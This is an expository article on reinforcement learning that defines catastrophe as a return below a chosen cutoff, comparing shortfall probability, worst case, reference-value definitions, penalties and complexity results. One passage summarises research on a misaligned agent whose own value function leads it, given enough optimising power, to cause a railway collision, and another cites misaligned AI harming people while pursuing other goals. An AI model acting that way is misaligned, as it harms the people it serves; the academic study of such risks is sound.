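# Defining catastrophe as a return below a threshold in reinforcement learning

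## Returns, policies and rare bad outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Researchers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. Most standard methods aim for the highest average total score, or return, but a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with an excellent average can still have a small chance of a disastrous result. One remedy is to set a threshold in advance and treat any run whose return falls below it as a catastrophe.

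### Scoring a run

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, s, and picks an action, a. It then receives a reward, r, and the environment moves to a new state, s′. If the probabilities of the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. Its model consists of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and the average rewards R(s, a). A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability that it picks a in state s.

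A single run yields a string of rewards. The return is their sum, usually with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) explains that discounting keeps the sum finite when a run never ends and favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting also shrinks late losses. A loss of 100 that arrives 300 steps into a run lowers G by only about 5, which can affect whether G falls below a cutoff.

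Writers use the word "return" in different senses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as the *expected* sum of discounted rewards, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for a policy's average. Here the return G is the sum from one run, so it varies between runs of the same policy.

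For example, a delivery robot at a junction must take one of three routes, each of which ends the run.

- Route A always returns 8.
- Route B returns 10, except that with probability 0.001 it returns −100.
- Route C returns 10, except that with probability 0.002 it returns −10.

### From returns to values

The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onward:

Vπ(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

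E stands for the average over all possible runs, each weighted by its probability. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the same average when the agent takes action a first and follows π from then on. At the junction, each route's action value is its average return. A is worth 8, B is worth 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−100) = 9.89, and C is worth 0.998 × 10 + 0.002 × (−10) = 9.96, so an agent that maximises value takes C.

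Most problems run for many steps, with far too many possible futures to list. The Bellman equation gets round this by tying the value of an action to the values available one step later. For an agent that always chooses the best action it reads

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ open in each. In words: an action is worth the average reward it brings at once, plus the discounted average of the best that can follow. Someone who knows the model can start from any guess at the values and apply the right-hand side over and over. As Murphy shows, every sweep cuts the largest remaining error by at least the factor γ, so the guesses close in on the true values.

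Suppose the robot must first cross a corridor to reach the junction, with a reward of −1 for crossing and γ = 0.99. The value at the corridor's entrance is then −1 + 0.99 × 9.96, or about 8.86. This calculation uses only C's average, so nobody can tell from 8.86 that one run in 500 ends badly. The same information is lost again at every step further back.

An agent that does not know the model has to learn from experience. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after each step:

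Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, a new estimate based on the reward the agent has just received and its current highest value for the next state. The bracket is the difference between the target and the old entry, and the learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that difference is added to the entry. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes tries another at random, because it can't learn about actions it never tries.

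Suppose η is 0.1 and the entry for route B is 10 when the robot has its first disaster there. The entry drops to 10 + 0.1 × (−100 − 10) = −1, and the robot avoids B for a while except when it explores. Each ordinary run on B closes a tenth of the gap back to 10, so after seventeen of them the entry is above 8 again, higher than the entry for the perfectly safe route. If the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the entry settles at 9.89 instead of fluctuating. The update is working correctly in both cases, because it is meant to estimate an average.

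### The distribution behind the average

The same policy produces different returns from run to run because the environment involves chance, and the policy may too. A policy therefore has a distribution of returns, and its value is the mean of that distribution. Bista (2026) points out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that two actions can have the same expected return but very different risks.

The distribution of returns also satisfies a recursive equation. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) write Z for the random return and state that Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γZ(s′, a′), where the reward, the next state and action, and the return from there are all random. They built a learning algorithm on this equation and obtained the best results at the time on a number of Atari games. They wanted to improve learning, and their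 agent still chose its actions by the mean, but an agent that keeps the distribution has information that the usual table of expected returns leaves out.

Learning the distribution is harder than learning the mean, at least while the policy is still changing. For a fixed policy, Bellemare and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the distributional Bellman equation converges on the right distribution. For an agent that is still improving its policy, they prove only that the means converge quickly. In their counterexample, one action always gives a return of 0, and the other gives 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability, so its mean is a tiny ε. An error of 2ε in the estimate for the second action is enough to make the first look better. When the agent switches, the estimated mean hardly changes, but the predicted distribution jumps from an even chance of roughly 1 or −1 to a certain 0.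 A steady average value during training is therefore no evidence that the probability of a catastrophe has settled too.

The distribution of returns also depends on the policy the agent actually follows, including any random exploration. In a standard textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge and is the best one for an agent that never missteps. But while the agent still takes an exploratory action one time in ten, it sometimes walks off the cliff.

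### Returns below a cutoff

The definition under study is short. Choose a number c, the cutoff. A run is a catastrophe if its return is below it:

G < c

The shortfall probability of a policy is the chance that its return G falls below the threshold c, written Pr(G < c). *Lecture 9* (Poupart, 2025), from a university course on reinforcement learning, lists a nearly identical quantity, Pr(Z ≤ z), among the risk-sensitive alternatives to the mean. The two differ only if the return has a positive chance of equalling the threshold. The worst-case return is the lowest return with positive probability. With c = 0, the three routes compare as follows.

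| Route | Mean return | Shortfall probability | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 9.89 | 0.001 | −100 |
| C | 9.96 | 0.002 | −10 |

Route C has the highest mean return, followed by B and then A. Ranking the routes by shortfall probability reverses that order. Ranking them by worst case also puts A first, but puts C ahead of B. So two people who both want to avoid catastrophes, and who accept the same cutoff and the same numbers, can still disagree about whether B or C is safer.

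They disagree because B falls below the cutoff half as often as C, but ten times as far when it does. The shortfall probability counts −10 and −100 each as one catastrophe. The worst case doesn't depend on frequency, so it would rank the routes the same way even if B's disaster came once in a billion runs. Other criteria account for both frequency and depth, such as conditional value at risk, the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. García and Fernández sort the alternatives to the plain average into worst-case, risk-sensitive, constrained and other criteria.

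In the table, a robot that takes A instead of C gives up an average of 1.96 units of return per run and avoids one catastrophe in every 500 runs, so it gives up 980 units for each catastrophe avoided. If it takes A instead of B, it gives up 1,890 units for each one. Whether avoiding a catastrophe is worth that much return depends on what the catastrophe is, which can't be determined from these numbers alone.

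Maximising the mean can reasonably be defended, because the mean weighs disasters by their probability, and a large enough penalty will deter any agent that maximises it. García and Fernández mention a helicopter-control contest in which crashes carried such large negative rewards that an agent could win only if it seldom crashed. If −100 expresses how bad route B's disaster is, and if good and bad runs simply add up, then B is better than A, and a designer who picks A gives up too much average return for safety.

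I think the reply is sound as far as it goes, but it asks a lot of the person who writes the rewards.

For A to have the highest mean return, B's disaster, which has probability 0.001, would have to score below −1,990, and C's, which has probability 0.002, below −990. If C's disaster were ten times rarer, it would have to score below −9,990. A designer who wants the robot to avoid both risky routes therefore has to know how rare each disaster is before choosing its penalty. With a cutoff, the designer only has to decide where disaster begins, but all returns below the cutoff are treated as equally bad.

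Variance is a poor substitute for a cutoff because it counts unusually high returns as well as low ones. Poupart also lists an objective that subtracts a multiple of the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, from the mean return. B's variance is about 12.1 and C's about 0.8, so this objective penalizes B most. But it would penalize a route that returns 10, except for a windfall of 120 once in a thousand runs, just as much, because that route has the same variance as B even though its return never comes near 0.

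A cutoff on single runs also differs from a cutoff on the average. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define catastrophe in terms of expected return in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also sets its threshold on expected performance. All three routes average well above 0, so a rule that compared the mean with 0 would count none of them as catastrophic, even though the robot loses 100 once in every thousand trips down B.

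### Chance and ignorance

Everything so far assumes that the probabilities are known. The 0.001 on route B describes chance within a known model, and Bellemare and colleagues stress that their return distribution describes this kind of randomness, not uncertainty about the environment itself. A designer may also be ignorant of the model and unsure whether the figure is 0.001 or 0.02, and at 0.02 B's average would be lower than A's. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the unknown transition probability as a random quantity. Each possible figure gives a different distribution of returns with its own mean, so the value is uncertain too. For a single run, chance and ignorance can lead to the same prediction. Someone who thinks 0.0001 and 0.0019 equally likely expects a disaster on the next trip with probability 0.001, just like someone who knows that figure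 for certain. Over a thousand trips their predictions differ, because the first person should give a 53% chance to seeing no disaster and the second 37%. More experience reduces ignorance but not chance, so the two need different remedies. Robust decision processes, in which the agent plans for the worst model in a given set, address ignorance.

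## Deciding which returns count as catastrophic

The comparison of the three routes used a cutoff of 0 without justification. In practice, someone has to choose the cutoff, and the choice can change which policy looks safest. The table gives each route's shortfall probability at three cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Route A (always 8) | Route B (10, rarely −100) | Route C (10, rarely −10) | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
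| −50 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | A and C |
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | A |
| 9 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | B |

At a cutoff of −50, C's disaster no longer counts as a catastrophe, so C is rated as safe as A. At a cutoff of 9, every run on route A is a catastrophe because A always returns 8, and B is rated safest although it has the worst disaster of the three. A cutoff that high counts mediocre runs as catastrophes along with disastrous ones.

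The example has no returns between −10 and 8, so any cutoff above −10 and up to 8 gives the same result as 0, and the designer of this robot doesn't have to be precise. Where returns are spread out continuously, every small shift of the cutoff reclassifies some runs, so it makes sense to compute the shortfall probability at several cutoffs before trusting a ranking.

### A fixed number

The simplest cutoff is an absolute one, such as the loss that would bankrupt a company. It works well when the return is in units that mean something outside the learning problem. But many rewards are points that an engineer made up, and then the cutoff is only as meaningful as the points. If the engineer multiplies every reward by ten, the cutoff has to be multiplied by ten too. Adding a constant to each step's reward is harder to correct for, because it changes the returns of long runs more than those of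 short ones. If a walking robot gets an extra 0.1 for each step it stays upright, then without discounting a run of 50 steps gains 5 and a run of 1,000 steps gains 100, so no single shift of the cutoff restores the old classification. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, removed such bonuses from the rewards for three simulated robots, so that the task reward would not already contain part of the safety goal.

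An absolute cutoff can also apply to an average. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that optimises its own value function instead of human values. The paper calls that function η-catastrophic if expected human value ends up at or below a fixed number η as the agent's optimising power grows without limit, whatever the starting conditions and optimisation method. In one example, an agent sets two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision, but the agent values the collision most. With enough power it causes the collision, so its value function is η-catastrophic even for η = 0.

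### One run or the average

Applying a cutoff to the return of each run is a different test from applying it to the average return. *R2L* (2025) applies its cutoff to single runs, training the agent to maximise Pr(G ≥ ρ), the probability that the return G reaches a preset level ρ. This is equivalent to minimising the shortfall probability, Pr(G < ρ).

If the average return is low, some runs must be bad. For example, if no run can return less than −100 and the average is −5, at least 5% of runs must return less than 0, since otherwise the average would be higher. We can infer much less about individual runs from a high average, as route B shows.

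A cutoff on single runs suits a designer for whom each bad run matters on its own, as a crash does. A cutoff on the average suits someone who makes a single decision before knowing how the agent will turn out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy had this one-time decision in mind when they defined catastrophic performance.

### Comparing with a world without the agent

A fixed threshold doesn't account for how good things were before the agent acted. An agent that reduces a thriving company to a small profit gets the same score as one that lifts a failing company to the same profit. Marklund and colleagues avoid this by measuring performance against two reference values taken from the situation.

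The baseline value, V∅, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The environment continues from its present state, and people do whatever they would have done without the agent. An agent that performs below V∅ has made things worse, but the harm may be as minor as a robot knocking over a vase. The definition therefore needs a second value to set a scale for the harm.

The two usual reference points are the best and the worst performance any policy could achieve. Marklund and colleagues reject the best case because an agent can fall well short of it and still do a lot of good. They also reject the worst case, which describes a capable agent that sets out to do harm, because the central worry about misaligned AI is an agent that does harm while pursuing some other goal. They compare such an agent to people who cut down a rainforest. The animals suffer badly, but much less than if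 people were trying to torture them, so the loss of the forest might look moderate on a scale that ran down to torture.

Their alternative is the orthogonal value, V⊥, which is the expected return of a sequence of states unrelated to the designer's preferences. Formally, the sequence is statistically independent of the true reward function and comes from the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Such a distribution might make every state equally likely at every step, or repeat one easily described state forever. People have usually spent a long time pushing their surroundings towards states they like, and V⊥ is roughly the return that would be left without that work.

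Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

This means the agent has lost at least a fraction η of the gap between the baseline value and the orthogonal value. Cross and colleagues use the same label, but their η is a level of human value, so a smaller η is worse. Here a larger η is worse because η is the fraction lost.

Marklund and colleagues work through a numerical example in which a point moves around a 48 by 48 grid whose edges wrap around. Rewards are positive near one cell, the seek state, and negative near another, the avoid state, and they fade with distance. The designer considers every position of these two cells equally likely. Because of past human effort, the point tends to start near the seek state. If nobody deploys an agent, the point moves one cell closer to the seek state with probability 0.8 at each step until it arrives.

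Averaged over all possible positions of the two special cells, each grid cell has an expected reward of exactly 0. A sequence of states that is independent of those positions therefore has an expected return of 0, which is the orthogonal value. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the quality of the starting state and 3.7 from the improvement that people would go on to make. No step can give a reward above 1, so no policy can get more than 10. Performance at or below 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic, and at or below 0.78 it is 0.9-catastrophic.

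With these figures, an agent that froze the world at its starting point would get a return of 4.1. It would destroy nothing that people had built, but it would lose the 3.7 of expected progress, which is 47% of the gap. Under this definition, stopping progress and undoing past work are the same kind of loss, and a designer who expects fast progress will more readily call an agent catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues admit that a drop from 7.8 to 0 on a grid is hard to feel strongly about, so they turn to the computer game Minecraft, in which players build structures out of blocks. Suppose that a player has spent a long time building a city, and would hate to see a city in which every building looks like a giant spider. If each of a billion cells contained a random block, there would almost certainly be no city and no giant spiders. A Python program for this uniform distribution needs only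 about 12 symbols, ignoring the parts that all such programs share, and 12 symbols are very unlikely to be enough to describe either city. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline and far above the worst case, as the definition requires. The argument is informal but convincing for this example.

The same three researchers had drawn the line differently in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026). There, catastrophe means performance below a safety threshold, V†, which can lie anywhere from half a standard deviation above the primordial value up to the contemporary value, V₀. The contemporary value is the best expected performance of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The primordial value is the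 best expected true performance of a highly capable agent that optimises a reward function equally devoid of information. If the primordial value were 0.05, the standard deviation 0.1 and V₀ 0.6, an analyst could put the threshold anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. The paper needs the threshold for a theorem about misspecified objectives, and any point in that range will do.

Marklund and colleagues later dropped a closely related definition because it relied on facts that aren't obvious. Finding the lower reference point requires knowing what a very capable agent with an arbitrary goal would do to the world, which is a large part of what the theory was meant to determine. The orthogonal value seems a clear improvement because it doesn't involve an agent.

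### Testing the definition

The newer definition still depends on who applies it, because both reference values are averages over a prior, a probability distribution that describes the designer's uncertainty about the environment, its present state and the true reward. Some of this uncertainty comes from ignorance, and the rest from not having had time to think. People may know what they want in some sense, but they can't write down all their preferences on the spot. Marklund and colleagues use the designer's prior rather than the agent's because designers often build a prior into an agent, and it would make little sense to judge the agent by one of its own parts.

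Two designers with different priors can disagree about whether the same agent's return is catastrophic. In the gridworld, a designer who believes the starting cell is no better than a random one would leave the 4.1 out of the baseline value, which would change every threshold.

The gap can even be negative. Suppose things are bad and getting worse, so that the baseline value is −3 and the orthogonal value is 0. The threshold for η = 0.5 is then −1.5, and an agent that improves matters from −3 to −2 counts as 0.5-catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues say that the definition is meaningful only when the baseline value exceeds the orthogonal value, and they regard the exceptions as contrived. That seems right for society as a whole, but less obviously so for a robot that enters a burning building or software that takes over a failing power grid. Anyone applying the definition to such a case should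 check the sign of the gap first.

Averaging can also hide a disaster. For example, a design process for the gridworld might produce an agent worth 9 in 99 cases out of 100 and an agent worth −10 in the remaining case. Its expected performance is 8.81, above the baseline of 7.8, so the process counts as beneficial. A cutoff on single runs or single agents would identify the bad case.

The programming language matters because it determines which distribution is simplest. It makes no difference in the gridworld, where every cell has the same expected reward, but it could in Minecraft. Marklund and colleagues point out that one could construct a language in which the best possible city has the shortest description, and the orthogonal value might then be very high. They consider such languages pathological and expect all the common ones to give similar answers, but they leave open whether there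 is a deeper reason for this. They also prove a general limit on how much probability a simple distribution can give to a set of states, but the limit depends on the share of programs that produce a member of that set, which also depends on the language.

For most practical purposes, the harder problem is likely to be estimating V⊥ at all. The value of acting at random is a poor substitute, though researchers often use it as the reference point when they report video game scores. At the junction, a robot that picks a route at random averages 9.28, so Route A, which never goes wrong, would count as worse than acting at random. Marklund and colleagues also reject this reference point, because random actions are almost harmless in some environments and ruinous in others, so their value doesn't mark a fixed place on the scale.

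### Labelled states

Sometimes the designer already knows what the catastrophe is and doesn't need to identify it from the return. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they think that including the cost of an explosion in the return is inappropriate when human lives are at stake.

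They define a set Φ of error states, each of which ends the run. The risk of a policy π from a state x is the probability of ever entering one:

ρπ(x) = Pr(some later state is in Φ | start in x, follow π)

An agent can learn its risk, the probability that a run ends in an error state, with the same methods it uses to learn ordinary values. It receives a second signal, which is 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the average sum of this signal over a run is the risk. The designer still has to choose a threshold, but it is an acceptable risk, ω, rather than a return. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest value among those whose risk is at most ω.

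Geibel and Wysotzki tested their method on a tank that feeds a distillation column. At each of 16 time steps, the controller chose the outflow, and its reward depended only on how close the outflow was to the ideal rate of 0.8. The tank's level also had to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. A controller that always chose 0.8 got the highest possible return, 0, even if the level went outside these limits, so no cutoff on the return could separate the runs that stayed within them from the runs that didn't. They also ran a risk-averse algorithm based on the variability of returns, but changing its risk setting had no effect on what it learned. Their own method treated violations of the limits as error states and could trade accuracy against risk. The total squared deviation from the ideal rate was about 0.008 when they allowed a 20% risk of a violation and 0.02 when they allowed 10%.

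Thomas and colleagues describe a car that hasn't hit a pedestrian yet but can no longer stop in time. They call such a state irrecoverable because every sequence of actions leads to a violation. The engineer only has to label the collision, and the agent has to work out from the dynamics which earlier states make it inevitable. If nobody can list the collisions in advance, a model can learn to recognise danger from examples, or a person can block dangerous actions.

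### Turning a label into a cutoff

A designer with labelled states may still want to use a method that works on returns. The obvious way is to attach a large penalty to every error state and then choose a cutoff. If every run with an error then returns less than every run without one, any cutoff between the two groups classifies every run correctly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) sets a penalty large enough to meet this condition for runs of the same length.

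Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward between 0 and 0.02 per step, and a crash gives a reward of −100 and ends the run. If runs last at most 500 steps and there is no discounting, a run with a crash returns at most 10 − 100 = −90, and a run without one returns at least 0. A cutoff of 0 therefore separates the runs that crash from those that don't. This can fail if runs last longer than 5,000 steps, because the robot may have collected more than 100 in reward before it crashes, which would keep its return above 0.

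With discounting, the translation fails much sooner. The returns below are for γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0.02 at every step before the crash.

| Step of the crash | Discounted rewards before it | Discounted loss | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.27 | −36.60 | −35.34 |
| 300 | 1.90 | −4.90 | −3.00 |
| 500 | 1.99 | −0.66 | 1.33 |

The crash at step 500 is just as bad for the robot and for anyone standing nearby, but the return of that run is well above the cutoff. In this example, only crashes up to step 391 count as catastrophes.

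A larger penalty helps only up to a point. To bring the return below 0, the penalty must be more than 302 for a crash at step 500 and more than 46,000 for one at step 1,000. Without discounting, penalties of 10 and 20 would be enough. If runs can go on indefinitely, no finite penalty is large enough for every crash, because a crash can always come late enough to make the discounted loss negligible.

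### Penalties that change behaviour

A smaller penalty may be enough if the aim is only to make the agent behave safely. Thomas and colleagues consider a world without chance, in which an unsafe state gives a reward of −C at every step for ever. They assume that an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps. An unsafe action can then bring at best the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and −C from then on, while a safe action brings at least the lowest reward, r_min, for ever. Comparing the two totals shows that the agent will always prefer the safe action if

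C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 0.02, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the penalty C only has to exceed about 0.0021 to guide the agent. This is enough because the agent chooses between actions by comparing future rewards, and anything it has already earned is the same for both actions. But if a run went wrong at step 500 anyway, it would still return nearly 2, so a penalty this small is far too small for an inspector who wants to find the bad runs by their returns.

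*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a wider class of deterministic systems. If failure always follows within a limited time once it becomes unavoidable, some finite penalty makes the best policy both safe and as good as any safe policy can be, and any larger penalty also works. The paper's penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure divided by the agent's time horizon, which is about 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The same exponential growth raised the crash penalty from 302 to 46,000.

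When outcomes are random, the penalty also depends on their probabilities. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for tasks without discounting. The formula takes the lowest ordinary reward minus the highest and multiplies the result by D/C, where D is the longest expected time to the end of a run and C measures how much the agent's choices matter. At the junction, C is the smallest difference between two routes in the probability of a safe ending. Runs there last one step, ordinary rewards lie between 8 and 10, and the smallest difference is 0.001, so the formula gives (8 − 10) × 1/0.001 = −2,000. The direct calculation for route B gave −1,990. The formula's bound is therefore slightly stricter than necessary at the junction, since −1,995 would also make A the best route, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues present the bound as exact. They also found that very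 large penalties slow learning, so their agent estimates a suitable penalty as it learns.

No penalty works for every set of transition probabilities if the agent discounts future rewards. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that for any discounted reward fixed in advance, there are transition probabilities under which the policy with the highest return is not the one most likely to eventually reach a target. They note that the proof carries over to the goal of never entering a forbidden state.

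For example, suppose one machine fails at the first step with probability 0.01 and is safe from then on, while another fails with probability 0.0001 at every step and is therefore certain to fail eventually. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is 0.0100 times the full penalty for the first machine and 0.0099 times the full penalty for the second, so the agent chooses the machine that is certain to fail. Raising the penalty doesn't change this choice because it increases both expected penalties by the same factor. This doesn't contradict Massiani and colleagues, who consider only systems without randomness and let the penalty depend on the system.

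Penalties are also a poor tool for a designer who accepts some risk. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or take a reward of 1 and then fail. Given the risk that the designer allows, the best policy is to take the reward with probability 0.1. But the agent always takes the reward if the penalty for failing is below 10, and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the reward is equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose 0.1.

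### Keeping the event separate

Most of these difficulties disappear if the designer records the error separately instead of adding it to the other rewards. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for safe arrival at a target in a deterministic environment. If the event happens at step N, its discounted signal is βᴺ, where β is the discount factor, and if it never happens the signal is 0. With β = 0.99, a crash at step 500 would give a signal of only 0.0066, but any signal above 0 is enough because no other rewards can outweigh it.

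When outcomes are random, a positive signal still means that the event is possible, but the size of the signal no longer equals the event's probability. Geibel and Wysotzki observe that a discounted risk underestimates the true one. They suggest that an agent can learn with the discounted risk, which makes learning more stable, and keep an undiscounted estimate to check against ω. Alur and colleagues show that a long-run average also works. If each step before a failure earns 1 and each step after it earns 0, the average reward per step over an endless run is 1 if the run never fails and 0 if it does. The expected long-run average is therefore the probability of never failing.

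### Small losses that add up

The opposite mismatch occurs when a return falls below the cutoff although nothing terrible happened at any step. If a robot receives a reward of −0.01 at every step forever, its discounted return with γ = 0.99 is −1. With a cutoff of 0, that return counts as catastrophic, while the return of 1.33 from the robot that crashed at step 500 does not.

Whether many small losses should add up to a catastrophe depends on what they stand for. If they are minor delays, the word "catastrophe" is too strong, and the designer should lower the cutoff or use labels. If each one is a small leak of a toxic chemical, the total may be what matters, and a list of dangerous states would miss it unless the state includes the amount leaked so far.

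Any return cutoff c can be turned into a label by adding such a running total to the state and marking the final states with a total below c as error states. This always works for runs that end, whereas turning a label into a cutoff requires the gap between good and bad runs described earlier. *R2L* similarly adds to the state the return that the agent still needs, which makes finding the policy most likely to reach the cutoff a standard reinforcement learning problem.

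## Minimising the probability of a return below the cutoff

Given a cutoff c, the most direct objective is to minimise the probability of a return below it, Pr(G < c). Operations researchers worked on this objective in the 1990s. *Minimising a threshold probability in discounted Markov decision processes* (White, 1993) derived the equation that determines the best policy, proved that one exists, and described two ways to compute it. *Target-level criterion in Markov decision processes* (Bouakiz and Kebir, 1995) studied the same equation and related long planning horizons to infinite ones.

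Filar, Krass and Ross (1995) considered the case where the long-run average reward per step, rather than the total return, has to reach a target. Xu and Mannor (2011) point out in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* that this case reduces to the probability of ending up in one of the sets of states that the process never leaves. A total return needs another method because every reward along the way counts. The problem has several names, and planners who work with costs call it a risk-sensitive Markov decision process. Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham (2014) trace this model to a 1998 paper in *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*.

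### Keeping track of the remaining target

An agent that maximises the mean can ignore its past rewards, because they add the same amount to every option it still has. An agent that minimises the shortfall probability has to keep track of them, because a run that has already collected 5 may be safe where a run that has collected −5 is likely to fall short. The solution is to add the remaining target τ to the state. This is the return that the agent still needs, and it starts at c.

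Suppose the agent receives a reward r, and let G′ be the return from the next state onward. The return from the present state is r + γG′. It falls short of τ exactly when

r + γG′ < τ, or equivalently G′ < (τ − r)/γ

After a reward of r, the remaining target becomes (τ − r)/γ. Dividing by γ compensates for discounting, because later rewards count for less and so the agent needs more of them.

Let F(s, τ) be the lowest shortfall probability that any policy can achieve from state s with remaining target τ. Then

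F(s, τ) = min over a of Σ P(s′, r | s, a) F(s′, (τ − r)/γ)

where the sum runs over the possible next states and rewards. When a run ends, F is 1 if τ is still above 0, and 0 otherwise. This looks like the ordinary Bellman equation without its reward term, because the rewards now act only through τ. The pair (s, τ) is the augmented state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, use the same number with the opposite sign and call it the agent's stock. It starts at −c and becomes (stock + r)/γ after each reward.

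The recursion has to find F for many values of τ, so one computation gives the lowest achievable shortfall probability at many cutoffs. This helps a designer who is unsure where to put c. But the best policy can differ between cutoffs, so a single policy may not achieve all these minimums. Xu and Mannor studied a machine that wears out unless its operator pays a random cost to replace it. They set five limits, from 5 to 9, on the total cost over 20 steps, computed the best policy for each limit, and ran each policy 1,000 times. The policy computed for each limit stayed within that limit more often than the other four did.

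### How the reward so far changes the best action

Xu and Mannor use a two-step example, with no discounting and a cutoff of 0, to show why the agent needs τ. The first step gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between action a, which always gives 0, and action b, which gives +1 or −2 with equal probability.

If the first step gave +1, the remaining target is −1. Action a always meets it, while b misses it half the time. If the first step gave −1, the remaining target is +1, which a never meets and b meets half the time. The best policy therefore takes a after a first reward of +1 and b after a first reward of −1.

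| Policy | Shortfall probability | Mean return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Always b | 0.5 | −0.5 | −3 |
| a when ahead, b when behind | 0.25 | −0.25 | −3 |

No rule that ignores the first reward gets the shortfall probability below 0.5 here, even if it picks between a and b at random. The switching policy halves it to 0.25, but compared with always taking a, the mean return falls from 0 to −0.25 and the worst return from −1 to −3. Catastrophes are half as frequent but three times as deep, so the average depth below the cutoff, counting runs that don't fall below it as 0, rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

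Xu and Mannor also prove that once the agent knows the time, the state and the accumulated reward, the rest of the history can't improve its probability of success. Randomising doesn't help either, because a randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones. Its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well as the mixture.

### The cost of computing the best policy

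The recursion is short, but solving it can take a very long time. Xu and Mannor prove this with the knapsack problem. Each of n items has a value and a weight, and the question is whether some selection is worth at least V and weighs at most W.

They turn the puzzle into a decision process in which the agent considers the items one by one. It can skip an item for no reward or take it for a reward equal to its value. After taking an item of weight w, the agent continues normally with probability 1/2^w. Otherwise it receives a penalty so large that it can no longer reach a total of V. An agent that takes items with total weight 3 therefore avoids the penalty with probability 1/8. So some policy reaches V with probability at least 1/2^W exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

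A fast method for minimising the shortfall probability would therefore also solve every knapsack puzzle quickly. The knapsack problem is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) proves stronger results for processes with whole-number costs. Its problem is slightly more general, because the condition on the total cost can combine several inequalities. This problem is EXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it. Even checking whether a fixed policy stays within a single spending limit with at least a given probability is NP-hard. By contrast, minimising the expected cost takes only polynomial time.

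These results are less discouraging than they sound, because the hard cases involve very large numbers. Suppose all rewards are whole numbers between −K and K and a run lasts T steps. The accumulated reward then lies between −TK and TK, so Xu and Mannor pair each state with roughly 2TK possible totals. They give the agent a reward of 1 at the end if the total has reached the target and 0 otherwise. They then solve this enlarged problem with standard methods. The machine has four states, 20 steps and costs of up to 5, which gives about 800 pairs. If the operator counted in cents instead of euros, there would be about 80,000. Computer scientists call such a method pseudo-polynomial, because its running time depends on the size of the numbers and not just on how many digits they have.

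Rewards that aren't whole numbers need rounding. Xu and Mannor round each reward down to a multiple of ε/T, so the total error over a run stays within ε. The resulting policy reaches the target V at least as often as any policy reaches V + ε. The rounding matters little if the designer doesn't care exactly where the cutoff is. But if many returns lie just above the cutoff, the policy may be much worse than the best one.

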